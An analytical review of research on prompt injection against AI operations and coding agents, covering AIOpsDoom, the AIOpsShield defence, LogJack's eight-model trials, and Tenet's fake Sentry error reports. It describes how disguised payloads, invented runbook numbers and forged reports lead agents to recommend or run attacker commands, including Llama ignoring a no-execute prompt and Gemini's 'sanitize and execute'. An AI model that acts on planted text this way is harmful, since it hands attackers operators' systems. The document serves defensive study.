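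They also conclude that "smarter" models are safer, because GPT-4.1 was more likely to notice that the planted entries looked broken and out of place. The evidence comes mostly from HotelReservation, where the attack failed nine times with GPT-4.1 and twice with GPT-4o. On the other two applications, it succeeded in 55 of 60 trials with GPT-4.1 and 58 of 60 with GPT-4o, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

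The applications had no real faults during these trials. The fuzzer's requests caused the alert, so the correct diagnosis was that somebody was sending the site bad requests. The attack might work less often during a real outage, when evidence of the true cause would compete with the payload. But an attacker can choose a time when there is no outage, so the trials are still realistic.

The success rate also counts recommendations, not break-ins. Some of these attacks might have failed if an engineer had to approve each repair.

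### Why HotelReservation was the hardest target

On HotelReservation, an outsider could plant text only in traces, which recorded only the address of each request. Web addresses can't contain spaces and certain other characters, so software replaces them with codes, such as "%20" for a space. The agent therefore received the false explanation as one long string of words and codes. According to Pasquini and colleagues, this often made the payload ineffective, and the agent ignored it.

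AstronomyShop produces a lot of telemetry that visitors can't influence, so the agent was less likely to come across the planted text. For every 100 requests from the fuzzer, AstronomyShop recorded about 5.5 entries containing the payload, compared with about 22 for HotelReservation and 75 for SocialNet. In four of the five failed attacks on AstronomyShop, the payload either never entered the telemetry or never reached the agent.

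The attack nevertheless worked more often on AstronomyShop than on HotelReservation. A few readable entries seem to have helped the attacker more than a larger number of garbled ones. Even the garbled text misled GPT-4o in 28 of 30 trials, so encoding alone is a poor defence.

The paper gives two different results for HotelReservation. Its chart of success rates shows 82%, or 11 failures in 60 trials, but its chart of failures shows 13, which would mean a success rate of 78%. The detailed results in the extended version contain 11 failures, which supports the higher figure. With either figure, HotelReservation was the hardest application to attack, and the attack still usually worked.

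### Attacks without an alert

The researchers also tested scheduled inspections, in which the agent receives no alert or other information about an incident and has to look for anomalies itself. They used Flash with GPT-4.1, the combination that had resisted the attack best.

Without an alert, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 trials: four of five on SocialNet, four of five on AstronomyShop and three of five on HotelReservation. The paper's text gives the attacker's goal as a downgrade, but its results table lists the malicious package source. With an alert, the same agent and model recommended that package source in 12 of 15 trials. Removing the alert therefore offered little protection, probably because the fuzzer had still filled the telemetry with errors for the agent to find.

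The extended version also tests a different alert, triggered by 30 failed logins in 60 seconds. The payloads now named the web server as the cause of the login failures. Flash and GPT-4.1 recommended the attacker's repair in all ten trials on SocialNet, the only one of the three applications with a login page. The method can therefore work without 404 errors, as long as the false cause fits the alert.

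### How well the results apply to newer models

These trials used GPT-4o from August 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025, both of which are now old. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of AIOpsDoom on models from 2026, so its 90% success rate is not a reliable estimate for current agents.

In *LogJack*, the closest later test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran an exact copy of a command planted in cloud logs. This is encouraging, but an AIOpsDoom attack succeeds whenever an agent recommends the harmful repair, even in its own words.

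*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026) still cites the attack when it describes telemetry as a channel that an adversary can write to. Operations agents are also now sold commercially. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, lists Amazon's AWS DevOps Agent and Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent among its references. But Pasquini and colleagues tested research agents, and a commercial product may have extra protections or narrower permissions.

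An attacker can also try more than once. If a newer model accepted a false explanation in only 5% of attempts, at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed about 64% of the time. Real attempts would not be fully independent, because a model that rejects one version of a payload may reject similar ones. The agent could also report the attack after any failed attempt, as GPT-4o did with more than half of the stock phrases.

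### Why attack detectors missed the payloads

A guardrail is a separate filter that can protect an agent by scanning text for attacks. Pasquini and colleagues tested three guardrails on every line the agent received, one line at a time. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 caught none of the payloads. DataSentinel, a research method trained to detect attacks adapted to evade it, caught 15%. None of the three flagged a harmless line.

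The researchers offer two explanations. Detectors mostly look for text meant to give a model a new task, but these payloads stay within the agent's existing task. The detectors were also trained mainly on ordinary prose, so they may be less reliable on text inside log entries.

A detector that reads one line at a time also lacks the information it needs to recognize a planted explanation. A statement that an outdated web server is causing errors might be a correct note from an engineer. It is suspicious because it appears where a username should be and nothing else in the system supports it.

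DataSentinel's 15% detection rate might be more useful than it sounds, because the attack leaves many copies of its payload and a company could stop the agent as soon as the detector flagged one. If the detector judged each copy independently, it would almost certainly flag at least one of the 29 in the SocialNet demonstration. But the copies differ mainly in their labels and the surrounding log text, so the detector may well miss all of them. The paper doesn't report how many attacks a rule like this would have stopped.

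In *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, Koetzle and Pasquini say public documentation leaves it unclear how many operations products use such detectors. They recommend AIOpsShield, which removes user-written text from telemetry before the agent reads it and so does not have to recognise an attack.

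## AIOpsShield: removing user-written text before the agent reads it

AIOpsShield is a program that filters a company's telemetry before its operations agent reads it. It replaces text that outsiders could have written with placeholders such as "User#12", so a false explanation planted in a log never reaches the agent. Pasquini and colleagues built it to stop their own attack tool, AIOpsDoom. When they repeated the attack on agents that used AIOpsShield, the attack never succeeded.

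Koetzle and Pasquini compare the shield to the standard advice that web applications should sanitise all untrusted input. Finding where that input ends up is harder than sanitising it, because an application may copy a visitor's text into dozens of different log messages.

### How the shield finds user-written text

Setup takes place before the company deploys the agent. It reuses AIOpsDoom's crawler and fuzzer, but the fuzzer sends a harmless marker, the word "CANARY", instead of a payload.

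1. The crawler lists the requests that the application accepts. Defenders can add any that it missed, since they know the application and can read its source code.
2. The fuzzer sends the marker through every input where it would otherwise plant a payload.
3. The shield collects the application's logs, metrics and traces and searches them for the marker, including versions with different capitals or in base64, a common encoding.
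4. For each kind of record that contains the marker, the shield derives a template, which separates the fixed wording from the parts that vary. It labels the parts where the marker appeared as untrusted.

Programmers call this taint analysis. It works like putting dye in a drain to see where the water comes out.

One of the fuzzer's requests to SocialNet, the test social network, asks to stop following a user who doesn't exist. With the marker as that user's name, the application writes this line, shortened here:

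`[2025-Jun-01 08:51:02] <warning>: ServiceException(errorCode=SE_THRIFT_HANDLER_ERROR, message=User: CANARY is not registered)`

A language model then writes a regular expression, a formal pattern that matches all lines of this type. It works from five copies of the line in which random characters replace the marker, because real usernames won't all be six capital letters. The program tests the pattern on these examples and checks that it extracts the marker as a separate value. If a check fails, the model gets an error message and tries again. (Records in a strict format such as JSON don't need this step, because an ordinary algorithm can work out their structure.) In simplified form, the template is:

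`[TIMESTAMP] <warning>: EXCEPTION_TYPE(errorCode=ERROR_CODE, message=User: USERNAME is not registered)`

Only USERNAME is untrusted. Now suppose that the agent is running and a visitor mistypes a friend's name as "maria_lopz". The log store keeps the full line, but the agent receives this:

`[2026-Mar-02 14:07:51] <warning>: ServiceException(errorCode=SE_THRIFT_HANDLER_ERROR, message=User: User#12 is not registered)`

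The agent still receives the time and type of the error. The same name always gets the same placeholder, even in later investigations, so the agent can distinguish one name that caused 300 errors from 300 names that caused one each. An engineer who needs the name can open the original log.

AIOpsShield would also replace a payload in the username field with a placeholder. Unlike a guardrail, it doesn't judge whether text is malicious, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording the payload.

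The shield also prevents the agent from noticing an attack. GPT-4o often recognised the standard manipulation phrases as malicious, but with the shield it would have seen only an unregistered user. Somebody else would have to check the original logs for planted text.

In the first version of their paper, from August 2025, Pasquini and colleagues describe a further step in which the program puts the original text back into the agent's report after the agent has finished. They warn against doing this if a second agent will read the report, because the payload could mislead it. A human reader is exposed too, since a planted explanation could reappear in the agent's diagnosis.

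### The repeated attack and the gaps it didn't test

The method assumes that defenders can know in advance every kind of record an application produces, that programs can split those records into parts, and that agents seldom need user-written text to solve an incident. Koetzle and Pasquini consider the first two assumptions straightforward to verify.

Setup produced 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for AstronomyShop. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated their main attacks, which had succeeded in 162 of 180 trials without the shield. None succeeded, and the shield replaced every payload before the agent could read it.

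This shows that the templates work, but the test was easy. The shield had found the untrusted fields with the same crawler and fuzzer that the attack used to fill them, and the attacker did not try to evade the shield. Nobody appears to have published an independent test.

A different attacker might find inputs that setup missed. The crawler and fuzzer send web requests, so they would not discover the remote-login usernames that LevelBlue used, or the names of files in cloud storage. A marker sent on a normal day won't trigger log messages that appear only in unusual conditions, such as a database failure. New versions of the application can also add messages, so the company has to repeat the setup.

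Pasquini and colleagues argue that defenders have the advantage because they can read the source code, which attackers usually can't. But defenders have to find every field that can contain user-written text, because an attacker needs only one that they missed.

Templates can also be wrong. Pasquini and colleagues call the automatic process a heuristic and recommend that people check the results, which seems manageable for 228 templates. As they describe the shield, it changes only records that match a template, so an unmatched record would reach the agent with its text intact. The agents they tested could also run commands. The shield checks the output, but the published template is written for complete log lines, so a command that splits lines could produce text that doesn't match. Withholding all unmatched text would be safer, but the shield would need templates for all the harmless records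 too.

Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that some messages have no regular structure for a template to capture. The shield also can't protect an agent from a malicious tool or other poisoned sources outside telemetry. Support tickets are a particular problem because the agent needs the user's description.

The 2025 version of the paper claimed that AIOpsShield "fully prevents" the attacks, along with any other hostile text that arrives directly through telemetry. The 2026 version drops the word "fully" and adds the warnings about faulty templates and unstructured messages. In the CyberWire interview, Pasquini also recommended restricting what agents can do and requiring a person to confirm high-stakes operations. Both measures would still help if some hostile text got past AIOpsShield.

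### How much the agent loses

To test whether agents need user-written text, Pasquini and colleagues ran an agent with the Flash design and GPT-4.1 on 12 fault scenarios from the AIOpsLab benchmark, with no attacks. They ran each scenario three times with the shield and three times without it. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the shield and 17 of 36 with it.

The paper lists the result for each scenario. Grouped by task, they are:

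| Task | Successes without the shield | Successes with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a fault | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Locating it | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Diagnosing its cause | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Repairing it | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

Pasquini and colleagues conclude that the loss is negligible. But the agent failed five of the 12 scenarios every time, both with and without the shield, so the shield couldn't lower its score on them. These five include all three diagnosis scenarios. The test therefore can't show whether the shield makes diagnosis harder, although diagnosis is a central part of the agent's job.

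The scenarios also covered only two kinds of fault, a missing database account and a wrong network port, and neither depends on what visitors type. A harder test would use a shop that crashes whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe. The agent would see that certain placeholders keep coinciding with crashes, but not that the names they replaced all contain an apostrophe.

Stable placeholders preserve some of this information. If a page fails only in one version of a browser, every error would contain the same placeholder, say "USERAGENT-42", so the agent could report the pattern and an engineer could look up the browser. The loss is greater in security work, because the attacker's text is often the evidence an analyst needs.

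### Storing the text separately

In *Agent-Native Telemetry*, He and Yu (2026) propose keeping user-written text available but separate from the rest of the record. They replace ordinary logs with records made of typed fields, such as a service's old state, new state and error code. Longer text, such as crash details, goes into separate storage. The agent sees only a reference to this text but can request it, and the text then arrives between markers that label it as untrusted.

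He and Yu planted 50 commands in web headers and crash reports, such as one telling the agent to report that the system was healthy. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 39 of them when it read plain text logs and 31 when it read logs in a common JSON format. It obeyed none with either version of the new system. But in 48 of the 50 trials with each version, the agent never requested the stored text, so only two trials per version tested whether the markers protect an agent that reads it. He and Yu acknowledge that they offer no formal guarantee. The markers may also be less effective against a false explanation than against a command.

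Stock manipulation phrases never worked in the AIOpsDoom study, but in He and Yu's tests with plain logs, the same version of GPT-4o obeyed 41 of 50 planted commands. Such commands evidently can work on operations agents, though it may be easier to get an agent to clear an incident than to carry out a specific harmful repair.

He and Yu's usefulness test is broader than the one for AIOpsShield. It used 120 incidents, including memory leaks, slow connections and faulty software updates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.87 with JSON logs to 0.90 with the simpler version of the new system and 0.95 with a version that also shows how services depend on each other. Agents can evidently diagnose many faults without reading free text. But the new format also changes much else, so the scores don't isolate the effect of removing text. The faults He and Yu list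 are again infrastructure failures. Their system also requires developers to adopt typed records in their applications, while AIOpsShield works with an application's existing logs.

For cloud logs, *Agentic Cloud Decoys* proposes dividing each record into fields the cloud provider generates and fields the client supplies. The investigating system would group events using only the provider's fields. It would shorten the client's text, neutralise special characters and mark the text as data before showing it to the model. The prototype groups events this way, but its developers have not built the other protections, which they consider necessary before deployment.

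*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of operations agents, likewise recommends treating telemetry as data and isolating instructions. This helps more against planted commands than against false explanations, while AIOpsShield withholds both from the agent.

### Why false counts and timings survive

Removing text doesn't change how many events happened or when. Fewer than two bad requests a second were enough to set off the alert in the AIOpsDoom trials, and they would still start the agent's investigation with the shield in place.

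An attacker could use this to provoke a harmful response without writing any text. Repeated failed logins to a customer's account might lead the agent to lock it. Bad requests sent from a shared network might lead the agent to block an address that many honest customers use. Searches that use a lot of computing power might lead it to rent more servers.

The attacker has much less control through counts than through text, because a count can't include a malicious package source or a vulnerable version to install. The agent has to arrive at the harmful action itself, and the attacker has to guess what it will do. Narrow permissions help here too, for instance by letting the agent recommend blocking an address but not block it.

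*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a related attack on automated security systems. It represents telemetry as a series of numbers, which an attacker can distort within set limits. In its example, the distortion makes unrelated events look connected, and a defence that relies on such connections mistakes harmless activity for an attack. AIOpsShield would not prevent this because the false information isn't in a text field.

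One possible safeguard is to compare different kinds of telemetry. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), another survey, proposes measuring how far metrics, traces and logs disagree, and treating them as consistent only if the difference stays below a threshold set using clean data. This check could expose a compromised machine whose false logs contradict the network's own measurements. The survey cautions that sources can agree and still be wrong.

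The check would probably not catch an outsider who floods a website with bad requests, because those requests really happen and appear consistently in the metrics, logs and traces. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes labelling data by source as soon as a tool returns it, which makes it harder to fake the origin of planted text, but lists flooding with events as an unsolved problem.

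## LogJack: eight models reading poisoned cloud logs

An AIOpsDoom attack counted as successful when the agent recommended a harmful repair. In *LogJack*, Harsh Shah tested whether agents would issue the harmful command themselves. In April 2026, Shah, who works at Amazon but ran the study independently, gave eight models cloud records containing planted commands. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B copied the planted command exactly in 86% of trials, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did so.

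### How the trials worked

Shah wrote 32 attack texts and 10 harmless controls, and stored them in an Amazon cloud account inside five kinds of record:

| Kind of record | What it contains | Attack texts | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudWatch logs | Messages from running applications | 13 | 4 |
| Error reports | Incident reports kept in Parameter Store, a service for settings | 6 | 2 |
| Build output | Messages from the automatic building and testing of software | 6 | 2 |
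| CloudTrail events | A history of actions in the cloud account | 3 | 0 |
| Lambda logs | Messages from small programs that run on request | 4 | 2 |

The planted commands would have widened access rights, sent data out, changed settings, created new resources or run an attacker's code. Many came with a plausible fault for them to repair, much like AIOpsDoom's false explanations. One log entry looked roughly like this, with placeholders for the details:

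`ERROR [TIME] [AuthService] Permission denied. Resolution per SOP-[NUMBER]: Run [COMMAND THAT WIDENS ACCESS]`

Each agent had three tools for reading records and two for acting. One of the acting tools took Amazon cloud commands, and the other took shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The test program intercepted every command, so none of them ran. It compared each command with a list of patterns for dangerous actions, such as changing access rights or downloading a script and running it at once. A trial ended at the first dangerous command or after eight turns.

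Shah used three prompts. The "active" prompt told the model that it could run commands to investigate and fix problems. The "passive" prompt added that it should only report its findings and not execute any fixes. The "encouraged" prompt told it to execute a fix as soon as it found one. Each model read each text five times under each prompt, for a total of 160 attack trials and 50 control trials per model and prompt.

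Shah argues that any user whose input causes an application error can plant texts like these. But the study placed finished records directly in the account rather than sending input through an application. In the entry above, the planted advice reads like the service's own message. A stranger's text would normally appear inside such a message, as in "User: [TEXT] is not registered". An outsider would find it even harder to plant a whole incident report. The trials measure how models respond to planted text already in the logs, and provide little evidence of how easily an outsider could put it there.

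### Hijack and influence rates

Shah counted a trial as a hijack if the model's first dangerous command matched the planted one exactly. The influence rate is broader and covers every trial in which the model issued any dangerous command. These are the results with the active prompt, together with the control trials and the number of attack trials in which the model detected the attack:

| Model | Hijack rate | Influence rate | Dangerous commands in control trials | Attacks detected |
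|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 22 of 50 | 0 of 160 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1 of 50 | 10 of 160 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 1 of 50 | 15 of 160 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0 of 50 | 14 of 160 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 2 of 50 | 16 of 160 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0 of 50 | 34 of 160 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 9 of 50 | 128 of 160 |
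| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0 of 50 | 115 of 160 |

The hijack rate excludes trials in which a model altered the planted command slightly or issued a dangerous command of its own first, which makes some models look safer than they were. Mistral's Devstral 2 copied the planted command in 15.6% of trials but issued some dangerous command in 57.5%, compared with 4% of control trials. Most of that difference must come from the attack texts.

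Six of the attack texts would have given the attacker remote code execution, the ability to run any program on the victim's machine. Llama and Gemini each tried to run the attacker's code in 29 of 30 trials, and GPT-4o tried in 22. The two Claude models never tried, with any of the prompts. Encouraging the models to execute fixes raised the number of attempts for the other five non-Claude models but lowered Llama's from 29 to 19, which Shah does not explain.

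Shah gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 2.3% for Sonnet's hijack rate. That calculation treats all 160 trials as independent, although they were five repeats of 32 texts. Repeats of the same text can give the same result. GPT-4o, for example, resisted one text in all five trials and obeyed another in all five. If the repeats added no information, the upper limit would be about 11%. Sonnet still did far better than most of the other models, but resisting 32 handwritten texts doesn't show that it would resist every text.

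### What the harmless records reveal

The influence rate can mislead because a model may issue dangerous commands without any attack. Some controls were reports of resolved incidents that included the commands engineers had used, and a careless agent might run those commands again. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of control trials. Shah notes that an agent that runs every command it finds in a log is dangerous even without an attacker.

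Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 15.6% of attack trials and 18% of control trials, so its influence rate shows no effect of the attack. Its hijack rate does show an effect. In 14 of the 25 attack trials with a dangerous command, the first one Opus issued was an exact copy of the planted command, which it is unlikely to have written without reading it. Opus may also have become more careful when it noticed an attack, which would have lowered the influence rate and hidden part of the harm.

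The attack texts probably did affect Sonnet, which issued dangerous commands in 31 of 160 attack trials and in none of the 50 control trials. Shah describes these as commands that Sonnet devised itself while investigating or repairing the fault, influenced by the planted text. If Sonnet were equally likely to issue such commands on harmless records, 50 independent trials without one would be extremely unlikely. But repeated trials of the same text may come out alike, and counting the ten control texts as ten observations raises the chance to about 12%. The evidence is therefore weaker than the raw counts make it look.

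A better control would be the same record with only the planted text removed. Shah's controls are different records, and none are for CloudTrail, so part of any gap between the poisoned and control results could come from the kinds of fault the records describe.

### Telling the model not to execute fixes

With the passive prompt, four models had a hijack rate of zero and three others stayed below 2%. Llama still copied the planted command in 30% of trials.

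Llama followed the operator's instruction on harmless records but broke it when a record contained a planted command. In the 50 control trials with this prompt, it issued no dangerous commands, down from 22 with the active prompt.

For the other models, two added sentences were a simple and effective protection against running the commands. But operators deploy many of these agents to carry out repairs, and the added sentences remove that ability. They also may not protect the agent's report. Shah scored only the commands that agents ran, so an agent that recommended the attacker's repair to an engineer without running it would have passed.

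### Why fake runbooks worked better than overrides

Shah sorted the attack texts into three levels. "Obvious" texts contained markers such as "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". "Disguised" texts looked like normal operational notes and cited invented runbooks (instructions for engineers on handling a known fault). "Obfuscated" texts split the command over several lines or hid it in structured data.

GPT-4o resisted an obvious injected instruction in all five trials but followed a disguised one in all five. The disguised instruction cited "SOP-2847", an invented standard operating procedure. Devstral followed a planted command to widen access rights every time, and its stated reason was "The resolution is documented in the logs."

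A procedure number looks more natural in a log than the phrase "SYSTEM OVERRIDE", since logs aren't used to override anyone. It also makes the repair look as if someone with authority has already approved it, and a debugging agent is supposed to apply approved repairs. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the same trend outside logs, where the most effective real attacks have come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through false pretexts.

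Shah concludes that models which detected obvious texts "consistently failed" on disguised ones. That is too strong for Sonnet, which neither kind ever hijacked. Shah also assigned the levels by judgement and gives no success rate for each, so we can't tell how much more effective the disguised texts were.

An agent with access to the company's real runbooks could check a procedure number. SOP-2847 would be missing or would describe something else. Shah's agents had no such tool. A company would also have to make sure that outsiders could not write to the runbooks.

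### Detecting an attack and resisting it

Opus detected the attack in 80% of trials and Sonnet in 72%, yet both sometimes issued dangerous commands. Shah takes this as evidence that detecting an attack and resisting it are separate abilities, and that detection often does not stop a model from running commands.

The totals alone don't prove that either model issued dangerous commands in trials where it had detected the attack. Sonnet detected 115 attacks and issued dangerous commands in 31 trials, which adds up to 146, and Opus's figures add up to 153. Both sums are below the 160 trials each model ran, so each could have issued dangerous commands only when it missed an attack. Shah does not report how often both happened in the same trial.

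In one trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged a text suspicious and removed the web address where the planted command would have sent data. It then issued the rest of the command, which changed a setting in a production system. Shah calls this "sanitize and execute". Gemini had treated the command as a good repair with one bad part, but all of it came from the attacker. If the attacker wanted the setting changed, the web address would have been a useful decoy.

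Models also resisted attacks without detecting them. Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder Next issued dangerous commands in 66 trials and detected the attack in 14. In at least 80 trials, half of the total, it did neither. The attack failed in those trials, but the engineer got no warning that somebody was planting commands in the logs and might try again with better wording.

### Cloud guardrails missed nearly every text

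Shah also passed everything the agents read through four guardrails, which recorded their results but blocked nothing, so they did not affect the models' performance. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught 1 of the 32 attack texts, the one containing "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source classifier from the company ProtectAI caught one and also flagged a harmless record. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail did not inspect tool results.

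Shah reports that the guardrails caught the same texts when they appeared without log formatting. The timestamps, service names and error levels seem to have made the commands look normal. Pasquini and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation after Microsoft's filter missed every AIOpsDoom payload. They had scanned one line at a time, while Shah scanned whole tool results, so giving a filter the surrounding text does not seem to solve the problem.

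This suggests extracting each message from its log entry before scanning it. Shah did not test that as a defence, and gives no counts for the texts scanned alone. Scanning messages this way could also cause false alarms, because real incident reports contain repair commands. A filter that flags every such command would make those reports useless to the agent.

Shah reported the failures to both companies. Google replied that guardrail bypasses fell outside its reward programme, "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is".

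### Fewer permissions and checks on commands

A company can limit the damage from an attack, even one it doesn't recognise, by following the principle of least privilege, which means giving an agent only the tools its task requires. An agent that can only read logs and list resources cannot grant an attacker access or install a program, even if planted text misleads it.

Agents that make repairs need more than that. For them Shah recommends a separate program that checks each proposed command before it runs and sorts it by risk:

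- it lets the agent read data without asking
- it holds any change until a person approves it
- it blocks changes to access rights and all shell commands

The program checks what the command would do, so a convincing runbook number makes no difference. In the Gemini trial, the program would have held the "sanitized" command for approval because the command changed a setting.

These rules would stop most of the attacks in the benchmark, but an agent could still leak what it reads. It could repeat a stored password in a report or put it in a link, as in the larger attack that Tenable proposed for Gemini Cloud Assist. The agent's read permission should therefore exclude secrets it does not need.

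Checking shell commands by pattern is also unreliable, since many different commands can do the same thing. Shah's own classifier used such patterns, and Shah calls it brittle. The company can avoid this problem by blocking the shell entirely and offering narrow tools instead, such as one that only restarts a named service. The agent could still do harm by restarting the wrong service at a busy hour, but an attacker gains far less from such a tool than from a shell.

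Some genuine repairs need the same command that an attacker would plant. A service may really need a permission it lacks, and a program that checks only the command cannot determine whether the fault is real. Shah reports that checks on proposed commands partly succeeded but gives no figures, so it is unclear how many attacks or useful repairs they would block.

### How newer models do on other injection tests

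Several of the tested models were already old in April 2026, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Shah made the benchmark public, but nobody appears to have published LogJack results for the newer models. The available figures for those models come from tests with other kinds of material.

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by the security company PromptArmor, plants attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. An attack succeeds if, for example, the agent leaks data or changes a system without authorisation. Attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% against Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The margins of error range from about two to four percentage points, so the order of neighbouring models could be due to chance. The results do not include GPT-6.2 Astra, the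 current version.

Developers' own tests usually give lower attack success rates. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injection attacks, so about 2.9% succeeded (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The Decoder reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 worked in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios, and that 2.0% succeeded within 15 attempts on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The figure for Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable 5.2, was 2.8% on the same benchmark.

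Results for a single model can differ widely between tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 3.77% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests. In PromptArmor's tests, it failed against 33.3%. Opus 5's failure rate was zero in the browser scenarios and 10.0% in PromptArmor's tests. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and set out to build ones that beat the best models, which helps explain its higher rates. A real attacker would have the same aim. TechRepublic also cautions that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

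Attackers are more likely to succeed if they can keep trying. VentureBeat reports test results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Shah also tested, from Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. Making many attempts is easy when each one is a web request that ends up in a log.

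Like LogJack, these tests plant instructions in tool output, the channel through which an agent receives logs. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 this way, for example. The closest match to a debugging agent is probably a coding agent, which also reads error messages and runs commands. For coding agents, Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) gives an attack success rate of 0.41% for Fable 5, citing Anthropic's system card.

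However, resistance to one kind of attack may not carry over to another. Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini to ignore planted instructions meant to extract sensitive information. In an email test reported by SecurityWeek, the success rate of one attack method fell from 99.8% with Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% with Gemini 2.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro still had the second-highest hijack rate in *LogJack*. A command presented as a fix for a permission error looks quite different from an attempt to steal private data, and the training may not have covered it.

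Based on the newer figures, current models would probably copy fewer of Shah's planted commands than most of the eight he tested. The figures are much weaker evidence of how models would respond to false explanations, which may contain no command to refuse. To find out, an operator would have to plant both kinds of text in the agent's own logs and score what the agent recommends as well as what it tries to run.

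## Sentry, Cloudflare and Datadog: fake error reports and blocked requests that agents acted on

In *LogJack*, Shah put the poisoned records directly into a cloud account. Tenet Security, an Israeli start-up, showed in 2026 how outsiders can get similar records into services that many companies use. In June it described sending fake error reports to Sentry, which collects errors from websites and apps. Coding agents read the reports and ran Tenet's code. In August it demonstrated an agent following instructions from a web request that Cloudflare's firewall had already blocked.

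The success rates and the counts of exposed organisations all come from Tenet, which sells protection for AI agents. SiliconANGLE (2026) covered the company's launch eight days after Tenet published the first demonstration.

### An error report that anyone can send

Many website owners add code to their pages that reports errors to Sentry, because they can't directly see when a page fails in a visitor's browser. The code needs a key, which Sentry calls a Data Source Name (DSN), to identify the owner's project. Any visitor can find the key in the page's code. Sentry treats this as safe because the key lets people submit reports but not read them.

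Sentry can't easily check who is using the key. Nutrient, a software company that received fake reports of this kind, explains why in *Emerging threats*. If web pages signed their reports, the signing key would also have to be in the browser, where anyone could copy it. Checking which website a report comes from isn't enough either, because an attacker can send reports from a script instead of a browser.

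Tenet calls its attack "Agentjacking". Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) and The Hacker News (2026) describe these steps:

1. The attacker copies the key from the target's website.
2. The attacker sends Sentry a report of an error that never happened. The report includes a "Resolution" section with a command to run.
3. A developer asks a coding agent, such as Claude Code or Cursor, to fix the unresolved errors in Sentry. The agent fetches them through Sentry's MCP server, the connector between Sentry and the agent.
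4. The agent runs the command, which downloads the attacker's program from npm, a public library of JavaScript software. The program runs with all the access the developer has.

The attacker writes the fake advice in Markdown, which uses ordinary characters to mark headings and code blocks. The connector keeps this formatting when it passes the text on, so the agent receives a "Resolution" section that looks just like Sentry's own guidance.

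The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, because Sentry is designed to accept reports from strangers, the developer has connected the agent to Sentry, and the agent has permission to run commands. Nutrient lists several places where the command would leave traces, including logs of the programs a computer has run and the addresses it has contacted, so Tenet goes too far in concluding that no security product can detect the attack.

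The sender of a fake Sentry report forges the whole record, whereas an AIOpsDoom attacker fills one field of a genuine error. A filter like AIOpsShield would therefore leave the agent with little information beyond the fact that a report had arrived.

### How often the fake reports worked

Tenet reports a success rate of 85%. The Hacker News gives this figure for several popular coding assistants together, while *Agentjacking* (Callahan, 2026) gives it for Claude Code alone. Neither gives the number of attempts, so the rate could come from 20 trials or several hundred.

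Tenet also says that more than 100 agents acted on its fake reports, at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. TechSpective (2026), which interviewed Tenet's chief executive, also says that agents at more than 100 organisations acted on them. The Hacker News instead gives roughly 100 as the number of organisations Tenet tested. If Tenet's description is right, it must have tested more than that, and the 85% may come from a separate experiment. A fake report does nothing until a developer asks an agent about it, so many of Tenet's reports may have gone unread.

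In most of the failures, the agent asked for confirmation before running the command, according to Pinggy's *Agentjacking* (2026), a post on a software company's blog.

Tenet says the attack worked even when the agents had detailed instructions to ignore untrusted data. In *LogJack*, telling models not to execute fixes protected most of them. That instruction is easier to follow because the agent only has to recognise that it is about to run a fix. To ignore untrusted data, an agent has to work out which data is untrusted, and Tenet had made its text look like advice from Sentry.

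### A blocked request that redirected a website

Tenet presented its second attack, "Ghostjacking", at the DEF CON security conference on 9 August. The talk's title began "Your WAF Blocked Us, That Was The Exploit" (Callahan, 2026, *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34*). A WAF, or web application firewall, filters out hostile requests before they reach a website. Cloudflare runs one for its customers.

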